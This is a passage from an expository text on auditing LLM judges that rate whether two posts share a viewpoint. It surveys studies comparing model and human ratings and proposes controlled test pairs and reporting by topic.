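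The evidence favours explaining the slogan and letting the judge interpret the post. The explanation can include the fact that supporters of the bridge use the phrase to mock its opponents, which someone can check. It should leave out the conclusion that the first resident supports the bridge, which may be wrong because opponents sometimes adopt a phrase meant to mock them. If opponents have started using this one, the explanation should include that too, even though the judge may then be unable to tell which side the first resident is on.

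## Comparing the judge with human raters

Suppose a researcher compares a judge with human raters on the two posts about the bridge. Three residents of the town, who have heard "Let the river win" used as mockery for months, say that the authors disagree. Three students at a distant university say they agree. A judge that answers "same" scores 0% when compared with the residents and 100% when compared with the students.

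### Building a human reference

The students lack the same fact as the model, so their agreement with it may mean only that both made the same wrong guess from the wording. Researchers who recruit raters online will mostly get people like the students, because few people have followed any one local dispute. The reference ratings should come from people who know the dispute, and the researcher has to check that they do. The test suggested earlier for models also works for people. Before showing the posts, the researcher can ask each rater what the slogan means and who uses it, and ask the same about an invented slogan.

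A second group of raters who don't know the dispute can help show why the judge disagrees with the residents, if they receive the same explanation as the judge. If these outsiders reach the residents' verdicts and the judge doesn't, the explanation was good enough and the judge failed to use it. If the outsiders also get the posts wrong, the explanation probably left something out.

With one rater per pair, as in the 2023 grouping study, there is no way to tell whether a disagreement between judge and rater comes from the judge's error or the rater's quirk. With two raters per pair, researchers can measure how much people agree, and with three they can make the fairer comparison described below. 600 ratings could cover 600 pairs once or 200 pairs three times. The second is usually better for evaluating a judge, because disagreement among the raters limits the score any judge can reach.

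Suppose two raters' similarity scores typically correlate at ρ. A perfect judge, which always gave the average score of everyone who might have rated the pair, would correlate with a single rater at √ρ. If ρ is 0.81, the limit is 0.90, and a judge that correlates at 0.55 falls well short of it. If ρ is 0.36, the limit is 0.60, and the same judge is close to it.

### Teachers' odd-one-out choices

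The most detailed comparison of human and model similarity judgments comes from education. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, used the odd-one-out task to test whether automatic methods could recognise when two experts had the same idea. They had two sets of texts:

- **Maths notes.** Eleven teachers and two language models wrote notes on what students understood in four lessons for grades 6 to 8.
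- **Essay feedback.** Thirty-two English teachers and four language models suggested revisions to 18 student essays.

Other teachers then saw three texts about the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most, ignoring tone, style and length. Ten maths educators made 640 choices and seven English teachers made 458. The researchers had worked out the instructions with six experts, using sample tasks.

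The three texts share a subject, as posts about one protest do, so a judge can't succeed by picking out the one on a different subject. But the evidence is indirect, because the texts are professional assessments rather than opinions in a dispute, and because school maths and essay writing are familiar to any current model.

Nam and colleagues tested 36 methods, including BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share. Sixteen embedding models measured the distance between texts, and topic models described each text as a mixture of topics. The LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered the teachers' question directly, five times for each triplet.

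The share of teachers who picked each text gives a probability distribution over the three, and so does the share of a judge's five answers. The researchers compared the two using the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ],

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three texts | 0.650 | 0.493 |
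| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring two texts at a time | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to the teachers on both sets, and it did better when it picked the odd one out than when it scored pairs. A judge would get a distance of 0.541 by giving a teacher's choice a probability of 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

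The comparison was hard on embeddings, however. They produce only pairwise similarities, so the researchers calculated the probability that text A is the odd one as

sim(B, C) / [sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C)].

If B and C have a similarity of 0.90 and the other two pairs 0.80, A is clearly the odd one, but this formula gives it a probability of only 36%. Texts on the same subject usually have similar cosine scores, so embeddings will score near the guessing baseline even when they order the texts correctly. On essay feedback, keeping only the top two-thirds of the embeddings' principal components (the directions in which they vary most) brought the best embedding model to 0.415, much closer to GPT-4.1.

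GPT-4.1's lead on the essays also depended on its settings. With more randomness in its answers, its distance rose from 0.374 to 0.444, which left it barely ahead of BLEU. With information about the essay assignment added to the prompt, its distance rose to 0.455, slightly behind BLEU. Neither change made much difference on the maths notes.

The judges were less sensitive to style than the embedding models. When the researchers rewrote two casual maths notes in formal language, five embedding models raised their similarity scores by 17% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude's fell by 2%. Two texts are a very small test, but a judge of viewpoints needs to be able to look past style, because people who share a view often write differently.

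### How far the teachers agreed with each other

Nam and colleagues don't report how often two teachers made the same choice, but the equal-probability baseline in the table gives some indication. When all the votes on a triplet go to one text, the baseline's distance is √(1 − √(1/3)), or 0.650. The maths notes average exactly 0.650, with no variation between triplets, so the teachers must have been unanimous on every triplet, probably because only one teacher saw each. If so, the maths data contain no information about disagreement. On the essays, the lower baseline of 0.493 means that teachers split their votes on at least roughly a quarter of the triplets.

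The teachers also rated how difficult each choice was. On maths triplets they found easy, GPT-4.1 matched the majority choice 70.6% of the time, compared with 44.1% on difficult ones. (An appendix gives 73.4% and 35.0%.) On the essays, it matched 69.6% of easy choices but only 25% of difficult ones, which is no better than guessing. Even good raters might disagree on difficult triplets, so the model's errors on easy ones, about three in ten, are more worrying.

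The only estimate of a human ceiling comes from an earlier version of the paper, also titled *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025). It scores the similarity of any two annotators as the share of triplets containing both their texts in which neither was the odd one out. GPT-4.1's ranking of these pairs had a Spearman correlation with the teachers' ranking of 0.683 for maths and 0.618 for essays. Rankings from random resamples of the teachers' choices reached 0.812 for maths and 0.906 for essays.

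The true ceiling may be lower, because the resamples were drawn from the same choices they were compared with. The resamples show how stable the ranking is, not whether a new group of teachers would produce the same one. A stable ranking required about 600 choices for the maths notes and 300 for the essays.

### Story details, arguments and policy documents

*GENIE* (2026) measures how original a story is by having a language model answer the same questions about different stories. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, then rated the similarity of thousands of pairs of answers on a four-point scale. Four freelancers rated 3,000 pairs on the same scale, with two people rating each pair. The researchers had hired only people whose ratings in a trial of 100 items followed the guidelines, which probably raised agreement. Each freelancer rated 1,500 pairs in about five hours, or about one every 12 seconds.

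| Feature of the story | Krippendorff's alpha, person and person | Krippendorff's alpha, judge and average of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Setting | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Characters | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Style | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Plot | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In *GENIE*, "perspective" means narrative point of view, such as whether a character tells the story in the first person, so the high figures for it are not evidence about shared opinions. There are few possible answers, so raters can easily tell whether two match. The freelancers agreed much less about plot, which involves more interpretation.

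A closer match to judging viewpoints is the comparison of arguments from public debates by Kim and colleagues. For the 100 pairs that two of the researchers labelled, an appendix also gives the judge's kappas:

| Raters | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, merged into two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 and researcher 2 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Judge and researcher 1 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Judge and researcher 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

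With two labels, the judge agreed with each researcher on 93 pairs, only slightly more than the 90 on which the researchers agreed with each other. With four labels, the judge did somewhat worse than the researchers. This is still the most favourable result for an LLM judge among the studies here, and it concerns real controversies.

The task was easier than comparing posts, though. A model had already reduced each essay to a one-sentence argument, so the judge didn't have to work out a position from hints. The raters had also helped design the labels, and the main dataset excluded fast-changing debates.

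Kim and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the human discussions by running their analysis on six forums published between May 2025 and February 2026, after the training cutoff of one of the models that wrote essays. But they don't report having people check the judge's labels on those forums separately, which would have come close to testing a judge on unfamiliar topics.

In the policy-document study, Semitsu and colleagues published every score their three experts gave in 30 comparisons, which covered 15 headings for each of two document pairs. Calculated from these scores, the average difference between two experts was 0.78 points on the scale from 0 to 5. The models' gap of one to two points was larger, so human disagreement doesn't explain all of it.

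Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the experts as high. Treating the published scores as evenly spaced numbers gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. Alpha is 0.76 for a British research agenda paired with a 2023 White House document, but only 0.52 for the same agenda paired with a 2025 White House plan. These figures may be too high, because the experts read a model's summaries and comparison before scoring, which could have pulled their scores towards each other and towards the models'.

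### Surveys and public consultations

Two other studies compared models with people but didn't measure how well people agreed with each other. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) used more than 13,000 comments from an employee survey, which a Claude model turned into 70 summaries with three themes each. Each theme had a name, a description and a quotation from an employee, and raters decided whether these were completely, somewhat or not aligned in meaning.

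Five models matched the human ratings 76% to 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest kappa but tied for the lowest raw agreement. Bedemariam and colleagues found that a model sometimes rated a theme as completely aligned when people had noticed that the quotation didn't fit or that the description covered only part of the theme. A similarity judge that made this error would group two users who both criticise the police, even if one wants better training and the other wants the force abolished. The study doesn't report how often the error occurred or how many people produced the human ratings.

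*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether language models could tell if a summary represented someone's opinion. It covered ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. For each of 4,500 ratings, a person wrote an opinion on a question and then scored a summary of other people's opinions on how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers. Language models scored the summaries for a test set of 900 ratings, given the same opinions and summaries. The correlation between model and human scores never exceeded 0.4, and was around 0.30 to 0.35 for representing the person's view.

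It is hard to say how bad this is, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. The study therefore has no measure of human agreement on representation, and a single rating contains a lot of noise. People also know what they meant by their opinions, which a model has to infer from what they wrote. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because a small model trained on 3,600 of the human ratings averaged about 0.48 on the same test set. That model learned from ratings on the same ten questions, so its score doesn't show how it would do on a new one.

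### Averaged references

The table in *GENIE* shows higher agreement between the judge and people than between one person and another, but the comparison favors the judge. Each person was compared with one other person, while the judge was compared with the average of two people's ratings. Averaging cancels some of the individual raters' quirks, so the average is easier to match.

If a judge correlates with single raters at r, and the raters correlate with each other at ρ, the judge's correlation with the average of k raters is

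r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people rated how well chatbot answers fulfilled a task, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.474. LLM judges correlated with single raters at 0.418. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.519, as the formula predicts. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the judges look better than people, although they agreed less with single raters than the raters agreed with each other.

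The same correction removes the judge's apparent advantage in the story ratings. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, the judge's agreement of 0.66 with the average of two raters corresponds to about 0.59 with a single rater, which equals the agreement between two freelancers. This is still a good result for the judge.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend leaving out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judge with the average of the others. This requires at least three raters per item. In their data, the omitted rater correlates with the average of the other two at about 0.55, and the judges correlate with it at about 0.49.

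Averaging over many items has a similar effect. Scores from the small model trained on opinion summaries correlated with individual ratings at about 0.48. When its average scores were used to rank five summary-writing models, the correlations with the human rankings were between 0.60 and 1.00. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two large groups of texts but too unreliable to decide whether two particular people agree.

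### Agreement among models

Five models may all judge that the bridge posts express the same view and still be wrong, because models from different companies train on overlapping data and can have the same gaps. If none of the five has learned that the slogan is mockery, they would all make the same mistake.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well agreement among models predicts their agreement with people. Their study covers 42 judges, counting variants of the same model, but the main comparison uses five: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. These five judged 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated every answer.

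| Criterion | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Task quality depends more on requirements that a rater can check, and on that criterion this difference mostly disappeared.

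Adding more judges would help only a little, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that judges share. If further judges had the same correlations as these five, the average of an unlimited number of them would correlate with one person's ratings of acceptable language at 0.207/√0.356, or about 0.35. The average of an unlimited number of people would reach √0.357, or about 0.60.

The survey study found a similar but less consistent pattern. Kappa averaged 0.48 between pairs of models and 0.39 between a model and the human ratings. It was 0.70 between Claude 2.1 and Amazon's Titan Express, but only 0.35 between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was lower than either Claude model's kappa with the human ratings.

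Mukherjee and colleagues studied the quality of answers, so their percentages may not apply to similarity of viewpoint. Deciding whether two posts contradict each other resembles checking a requirement, but deciding whether a mild critic and a fierce one share a perspective is more subjective. If the question has a single right answer, disagreement among models still shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, especially on an unfamiliar topic, where the models are likely to lack the same facts.

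### When a model estimates a group better than its members do

So far, human ratings have served as the standard. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that one estimate from a model is often a better guide to what a group thinks than a few human ratings.

One study used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 people from a group, such as American women, had said whether they personally found it toxic. The share who said yes served as the correct answer. Other people and several language models then estimated that share without seeing the ratings. For women, men and non-binary people, a single estimate from a GPT model had a smaller error than a single person's estimate. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings from women.

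If 70% of a group finds a comment toxic, a randomly chosen member's yes or no amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, and both are far from 70%. The average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and averaging the answers of k members reduces it to 0.21/k. A model that always estimates 50% is wrong by 20 points, which is a squared error of 0.04. It takes at least six people to do better, even though the model's estimate isn't very good.

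For the average of k estimates, Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error as

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where μ is the systematic error, V is the variance of single estimates around their own average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Asking more people or running the model again shrinks only the last term. Models have an advantage with small budgets because their estimates vary little, as long as μ is also small.

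The argument is sound under these conditions, and it applies to similarity judgments when the aim is to estimate how a group would judge a pair on average. If a researcher has only one rater per pair, a disagreement between the rater and the judge doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong. The argument doesn't apply when the aim is to establish what the people who wrote the posts meant, since most of a group can misread a post. Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering can make its estimates worse, because the model starts applying its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

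On an unfamiliar topic, μ may not be small. Suppose 90% of the town's residents would say that the two bridge posts express different viewpoints. One resident's answer has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A model that interprets the slogan literally might estimate this share at only 10%, a squared error of 0.64. One resident's answer would then be much more accurate than the model's estimate, and running the model a hundred times would not help.

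The same model might estimate the students' average very accurately, because both make the same literal reading. So a model could pass a test of estimating group opinion and still misjudge the dispute, if the group in the test didn't know the topic.

Amin and colleagues predict that models will do worse on groups that are rare in the training data, and they list these groups among the cases where people are still indispensable. The residents of one small town are such a group. But the toxicity experiment looked at large groups and didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

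### Reporting agreement by topic

Human agreement in the studies above ranged from 0.43 to 0.76 across story features and from 0.52 to 0.76 across pairs of policy documents. A single figure for a whole dataset hides such differences. If a judge matches people on 90% of 80 pairs about familiar topics and 50% of 20 pairs about unfamiliar ones, its overall agreement is 82%, and a reader might trust it equally on both kinds of topic.

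Chance correction doesn't solve this, and combining topics can even produce a high kappa for a judge that ignores viewpoint. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs about a protest and 100 about a tax. People label 90 of the protest pairs "same" and 90 of the tax pairs "different". The judge answers "same" for every protest pair and "different" for every tax pair, regardless of what the authors think.

| Pairs | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
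|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Tax | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Both together | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Within each topic, the judge can't distinguish agreement from disagreement at all. Its combined kappa of 0.80 comes entirely from identifying which topic has more like-minded authors. Real datasets could contain this pattern if, for example, a researcher collected the protest posts from one political forum and the tax posts from several.

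A useful report gives the number of pairs for each topic, the agreement between people, and the judge's agreement with people, with both agreement figures measured against the same kind of reference. With 30 pairs per topic, the difference between 80% agreement on a familiar topic and 65% on an unfamiliar one could easily be chance. Even with thousands of pairs, a gap between one familiar topic and one unfamiliar topic could come from some other difference between them, such as how openly people state their views. Attributing the gap to unfamiliarity requires several topics of each kind.

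## Testing the judge with controlled pairs

Comparing a judge with people takes hundreds of ratings, and for an unfamiliar topic the raters have to know the dispute. A researcher can find many of the judge's faults with less work by writing controlled pairs, which are pairs of texts whose correct verdict the writer knows in advance. For example, one text might be "The council should build the bridge" and the other the same sentence with "not" inserted after "should". The two versions disagree about the bridge, so a judge that rates them as sharing a perspective is wrong.

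Some tests can reveal a fault in the judge even when nobody knows the correct verdict. For example, if a judge finds that two posts share a perspective, it should find the same when their order is reversed.

Tests like these are better at exposing an unreliable judge than at confirming that a judge is reliable. A judge that can tell "should" from "should not" may still misread "Let the river win", and only people who know the dispute can establish how often it makes such mistakes with real posts.

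### One changed sentence in a long document

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in each of thousands of Wikipedia articles and asked seven language models to score the similarity of the changed and unchanged versions from 0 to 100. A program made each change by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. The changed sentence had up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, taken either from the same article or from an unrelated one. The combinations gave 4,200 settings, with at least 100 documents in each.

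The shortest documents were single sentences, and the models compared each one with its negation. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave these pairs an average score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 52. A researcher who counted any score above 50 as agreement would conclude from Sol's average that the sentences agreed, even though one denies the other. Sol's scoring is still defensible, because the models were not asked whether the documents agreed. The prompt reserved scores up to 25 for documents with "fundamentally different subject matter, topics, ideas, or context", and a sentence has the same subject as its negation.

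The models differed even more on long documents. When one sentence was negated in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. All seven models gave longer documents higher scores, which makes sense if the score measures how much two texts have in common. This is a problem for comparing viewpoints because one sentence can determine the writer's position, as when a user describes a protest for ten sentences and then writes, "I do not support it."

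All seven models penalised negation most, a replaced name less and a swapped conjunction least. This is an improvement on the small models of 2021, which failed to detect negation in the test by Körner and colleagues. However, the program always negated sentences with the word "not", so the models may have reacted to the word rather than to the change in meaning. A test of viewpoints should also include opposition expressed without "not", such as "The bridge is a waste of money".

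GPT-4o and Gemma 4 scored documents up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, when the change came in the first half. The position of the change moved the other models' scores by about one point at most. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and change, scores were higher when the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a changed sentence contradicts its original surroundings but not unrelated ones. If so, the models give lower scores partly because the document contradicts itself. Real opponents of a bridge usually argue against it from beginning to end, so a better controlled pair would change the whole post.

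The researchers also tested Gemma 4 with different prompts on the same documents. The average score it gave documents with a negated sentence was 81 with the original prompt. The average rose to 91 when they removed the descriptions of the score bands, and fell to 64 with a scale that reserved its top level for complete equivalence. The choice of prompt alone could therefore move the average by 27 points.

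For a fourth prompt, meant to be more formal, Gemma listed the facts in each document as a subject, a relation and an object, and a program measured how much the two lists overlapped. This didn't work. Documents compared with themselves should score 100, but they averaged 58 because Gemma worded the same facts differently each time. Documents with a changed sentence outscored identical ones of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons, not far from the 50% expected if the changes had no effect. Running the same post through twice is a good test to run before using any method that splits posts into parts to compare them, as StructSim does with design ideas.

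With the original prompt, the models were also somewhat inconsistent. When they scored the same single-sentence pair in two separate calls, the two scores were identical 19% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average.

This is direct evidence about similarity scoring by fairly recent models, but not about viewpoints or unfamiliar topics. The articles came from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which the models' training data almost certainly covered.

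### Pairs built from a graph of facts

A knowledge graph stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "Norway, shares border with, Russia". In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) used four such graphs to build passages whose similarity they knew in advance. The graphs covered general knowledge, finance, interactions between species, and drugs.

To make a similar pair, the researchers drew a small set of connected facts from a graph and had GPT-4o write two passages expressing them in different words. For a dissimilar pair, they altered the facts before GPT-4o wrote one of the passages. They removed or replaced a thing or a relation, often several times in one passage. GPT-4o then extracted the facts from every passage, and the researchers kept only passages whose extracted facts matched the graph exactly. A person who checked 100 passages found 99 correct,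 though two people agreed that only 75 read naturally.

Five LLM judges answered "yes" or "no" to whether the passages were semantically similar. Half the pairs were similar, so a judge that always answered "yes" would find every similar pair and be right half the time. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667.

The table gives the F1 of two of the stronger judges on edits to relations.

| Graph | Deleted relation, GPT-4o | Deleted relation, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Replaced relation, GPT-4o | Replaced relation, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
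|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.585 | 0.684 | 0.731 | 0.778 |
| Finance | 0.652 | 0.745 | 0.852 | 1.000 |
| Species | 0.684 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.758 |
| Drugs | 0.738 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.974 |

Most judges did little better on deleted relations than a program that always answers "yes". On the species graph, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and a small language-inference model all scored 0.672, which suggests they answered "yes" to nearly everything.

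It is debatable whether these answers were wrong. The passages about general knowledge contained about 12 relationships on average, and the edited versions about 9 or 10. The prompt told the judges to answer "no" if the passages described different concepts or different relationships, but it didn't say what to answer if one passage left some relationships out. If one resident gives three reasons for opposing a bridge and another gives two of the same reasons, most people would say they share a perspective. The correct verdict on a controlled pair depends on how its writer defines a shared perspective, so the judge needs that definition too.

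The replaced relations are more relevant to viewpoints. In the finance and drug graphs, many replacements reversed a claim, for example by changing "increases effect" to "decreases effect". Gemini 1.5 Pro detected nearly all of these. In the other two graphs, a replacement might change "director" to "cast member", and Gemini did much worse. Even these 2024 models could apparently tell when two passages made opposite claims about the same things, at least when the passages stated them openly.

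Wei and colleagues conclude that older methods, such as embeddings and counts of shared words, outperform most LLM judges when a passage leaves things out. But the comparison favoured the older methods, because the researchers used part of the data to choose the cut-off score that gave each of them its best F1. The LLM judges were given no examples of where the cut-off should be.

A researcher could build viewpoint pairs in a similar way. The facts might be "Ana, supports, the bridge" and "the bridge, threatens, the wetlands", and changing "supports" to "opposes" would reverse Ana's view. If the names and slogans were invented, no model could have learned about the dispute in training. However, a model writing from a list of facts tends to state them directly, while residents hint, joke and leave things out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that edits to a graph don't capture changes in tone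 or implied meaning.

### Order, scale and reasons

Most evidence on how the order of texts affects LLM judges comes from tasks in which they choose the better of two texts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight LLM judges compared pairs of chatbot answers containing advertising, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders, and even the most stable judge had a rate of 24.4%.

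Average accuracy can hide this fault. Three models in *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Quebec French, chose the sentence labelled A 82% to 92% of the time. Each was right in only one of the two orders on about 80% of sentence pairs. A program that always chose A would average 50% accuracy across the two orders but never get a pair right in both. *QFrBLiMa* therefore also reports the share of pairs that a model got right in both orders, which was only 7% to 12% for these three.

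A judge that answers "same" or "different" has no A or B to favour, so order may matter less. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) had eight models rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. They were repeating a psychology experiment in which people gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, rating North Korea as more like China than China was like North Korea. They tried 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting. They report that nine showed the human pattern when the two orders were in separate prompts and no significant order effect when one prompt contained both, though their table lists only eight. Chance alone would produce a significant effect in nearly five of 96 tests, on average.

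This doesn't establish that order was harmless. The test looked for a consistent shift across all 21 pairs, so a model that raised some scores and lowered others would have passed. Asking for both orders in one prompt is also a poor check, because the model can repeat its first answer. An audit should use separate calls and count how many individual verdicts change. It should also repeat some pairs in their original order to measure noise. If verdicts change on 8% of exact repeats and 9% of swaps, the changes are mostly noise rather than an effect of order.

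Changing the rating scale can also affect a judge's scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in range. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which falls if one set of scores is consistently higher than the other.

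| Scale | All 150 items | 25 pairs of sentences rated for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but the 0–100 scale did slightly better for sentence similarity. With only 25 pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance. These figures are for averaged scores, and GPT-4o alone reached only 0.816 on the 0–5 scale.

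The study gives a better reason not to change scales mid-project. The researchers converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how closely those scores agreed across the three scales. For a small Mistral model, agreement was 0.939 on sentence similarity but only 0.479 on the quality of open-ended answers. The scale seems to matter most when the question is vague, and "How similar are these people's perspectives?" is vaguer than most questions about everyday sentences.

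Asking for a reason before the score may help, because a model writes its answer in order and a reason that follows the score cannot influence it. Xiao and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4 on the 659 word pairs that people had rated for similarity and relatedness. When the model gave its scores before the reason, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.818 across the two measures. With a one-sentence reason first, it rose to 0.854, and with two sentences, to 0.858.

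Xiao and colleagues also found that removing the descriptions of the scale and the worked examples lowered the average from 0.858 to 0.839, and that averaging the scores of three different models raised it to 0.886. They tested only pairs of single words, and they compared prompts on only one model. Giving a reason can't supply a fact the model lacks, and Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse.

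### Writing the pairs

An audit of a similarity judge should vary the subject and the opinion separately. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) illustrates why. It compared sentences that had the same or different grammatical structure and the same or different meaning. In the models' internal representations, sentences that shared both were more similar than sentences that shared neither, which alone would have suggested that the representations captured meaning. But pairs that shared only one showed that structure influenced the representations more than meaning did, whereas meaning had the stronger influence on human similarity ratings.

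Suppose every pair used to test judgments of viewpoint begins with the post "The bridge will bring this town back to life." The judge has to decide whether the second post expresses the same perspective on the same subject.

| Second post | Correct verdict | Judge that matches subjects | Judge that matches attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Build the bridge. Our shops need visitors." | Same | Same | Same |
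| "The bridge will kill this town." | Different | Different opinion missed: "same" | Different |
| "The library will bring this town back to life." | Different | Different | Different subject missed: "same" |
| "The library will kill this town." | Different | Different | Different |

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, a judge that ignores opinions scores 75%, as does one that ignores subjects or one that always answers "different". A judge that always answers "same" scores 25%. The overall percentage is therefore nearly useless, and the audit should report each row separately. The second row exposes a judge that mistakes a shared subject for a shared opinion.

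An attitude-matching judge would also fail on "Anyone who votes against the bridge is a fool", which sounds hostile but supports the bridge. The audit needs some pairs like this, in which people agree in opposite tones, and others in which one post quotes an opposing view. Körner and colleagues wrote examples such as "Some say banning gay marriage goes against their human rights. But it is not." A judge that only looks for familiar claims may attribute the quoted view to the writer, who rejects it.

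Calculating what trivial answers would score is useful for any set of pairs. Körner and colleagues' model scored 43.4% on their hand-written pairs. Always answering "same side" would have scored 42.9%, and always answering "different sides" would have scored 57.1%. For groups of users, the equivalent is to score random groups and one large group, as with the Coverage measure in Mehta and Goldwasser's 2024 study.

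The posts in the table state their opinions openly, so some pairs on unfamiliar topics should instead depend on a fact or slogan that the posts don't explain. The familiar set needs the same proportion of such pairs, using facts or slogans that appear in the judge's training data. Otherwise the unfamiliar set will be harder for reasons unrelated to the judge's training.

Invented disputes are certain to be unfamiliar to the judge, but nobody can interpret an invented slogan without an explanation. Invented disputes can so test whether a judge uses an explanation in the prompt. To test a judge without an explanation, the researcher needs real, recent disputes and someone who knows them well enough to write the pairs.

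### Running the audit

1. **Fix the procedure.** Choose one version of the model, one prompt and one scale, and don't change them during the audit.
2. **Choose the topics.** Find at least 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar ones, and leave out the doubtful cases.
3. **Write the pairs and have someone else check them.** The checker should know the dispute and should not see the intended verdicts. Remove pairs on which the writer and checker disagree.
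4. **Give some texts to the judge twice.** It should find that each text has the same perspective as itself.
5. **Run every pair in both orders,** in separate calls, and repeat a sample in the original order.
6. **Replace the names** of people, parties and places with invented ones in pairs whose wording settles the verdict.
7. **Have other people judge the pairs.** They should know the disputes but should not have helped to write or check the pairs. If the checker's verdicts counted as the human result, people would score 100%, because step 3 removed every pair that the checker got "wrong".
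8. **Compare the results** with the trivial answers, and report familiar and unfamiliar topics separately.

Replacing names shows whether the judge relies on what it associates with a person or party instead of on the text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) gave ChatGPT and LLaMA the same statements about immigration policy with different party labels, and the labels significantly affected whether the models called a statement positive, negative or neutral. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), replacing politicians' names with plausible fictional ones made the models' judgments of sentiment somewhat more reliable. But a name is sometimes necessary evidence. "I'm with Reyes" expresses a view on the bridge only to someone who knows what Reyes thinks of it, so a changed verdict on that post wouldn't be a fault.

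No single check is enough, because each leaves some faults undetected.

| Check | Fault it exposes | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical texts | Noise so large that the judge fails to recognise a perfect match | Matching by wording, which gives the right answer here |
| Same subject, opposite opinions | Mistaking a shared subject for a shared opinion | Matching by tone |
| Same opinion, opposite tones | Matching by tone | Matching by subject |
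| Order swap | Verdicts that depend on which text comes first | Mistakes that the judge makes in both orders |
| Replaced names | Reliance on associations with a person or party | Ignorance of what a real person or party stands for |
| Trivial answers | High scores that require no reading | Misreadings by a judge that does better than a trivial answer |
| Unfamiliar topics, with human results | A loss of accuracy that people don't share | Problems with real posts that the written pairs don't resemble |

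### A worked example and its sample size

The following numbers are invented. A researcher writes two sets of paired posts, one on familiar topics and one on unfamiliar topics. Both posts in a pair concern the same subject, and in half the pairs in each set, they express the same opinion. The judge and a group of people who know the disputes classify the following shares of pairs correctly.

| | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics | Drop |
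|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| People | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

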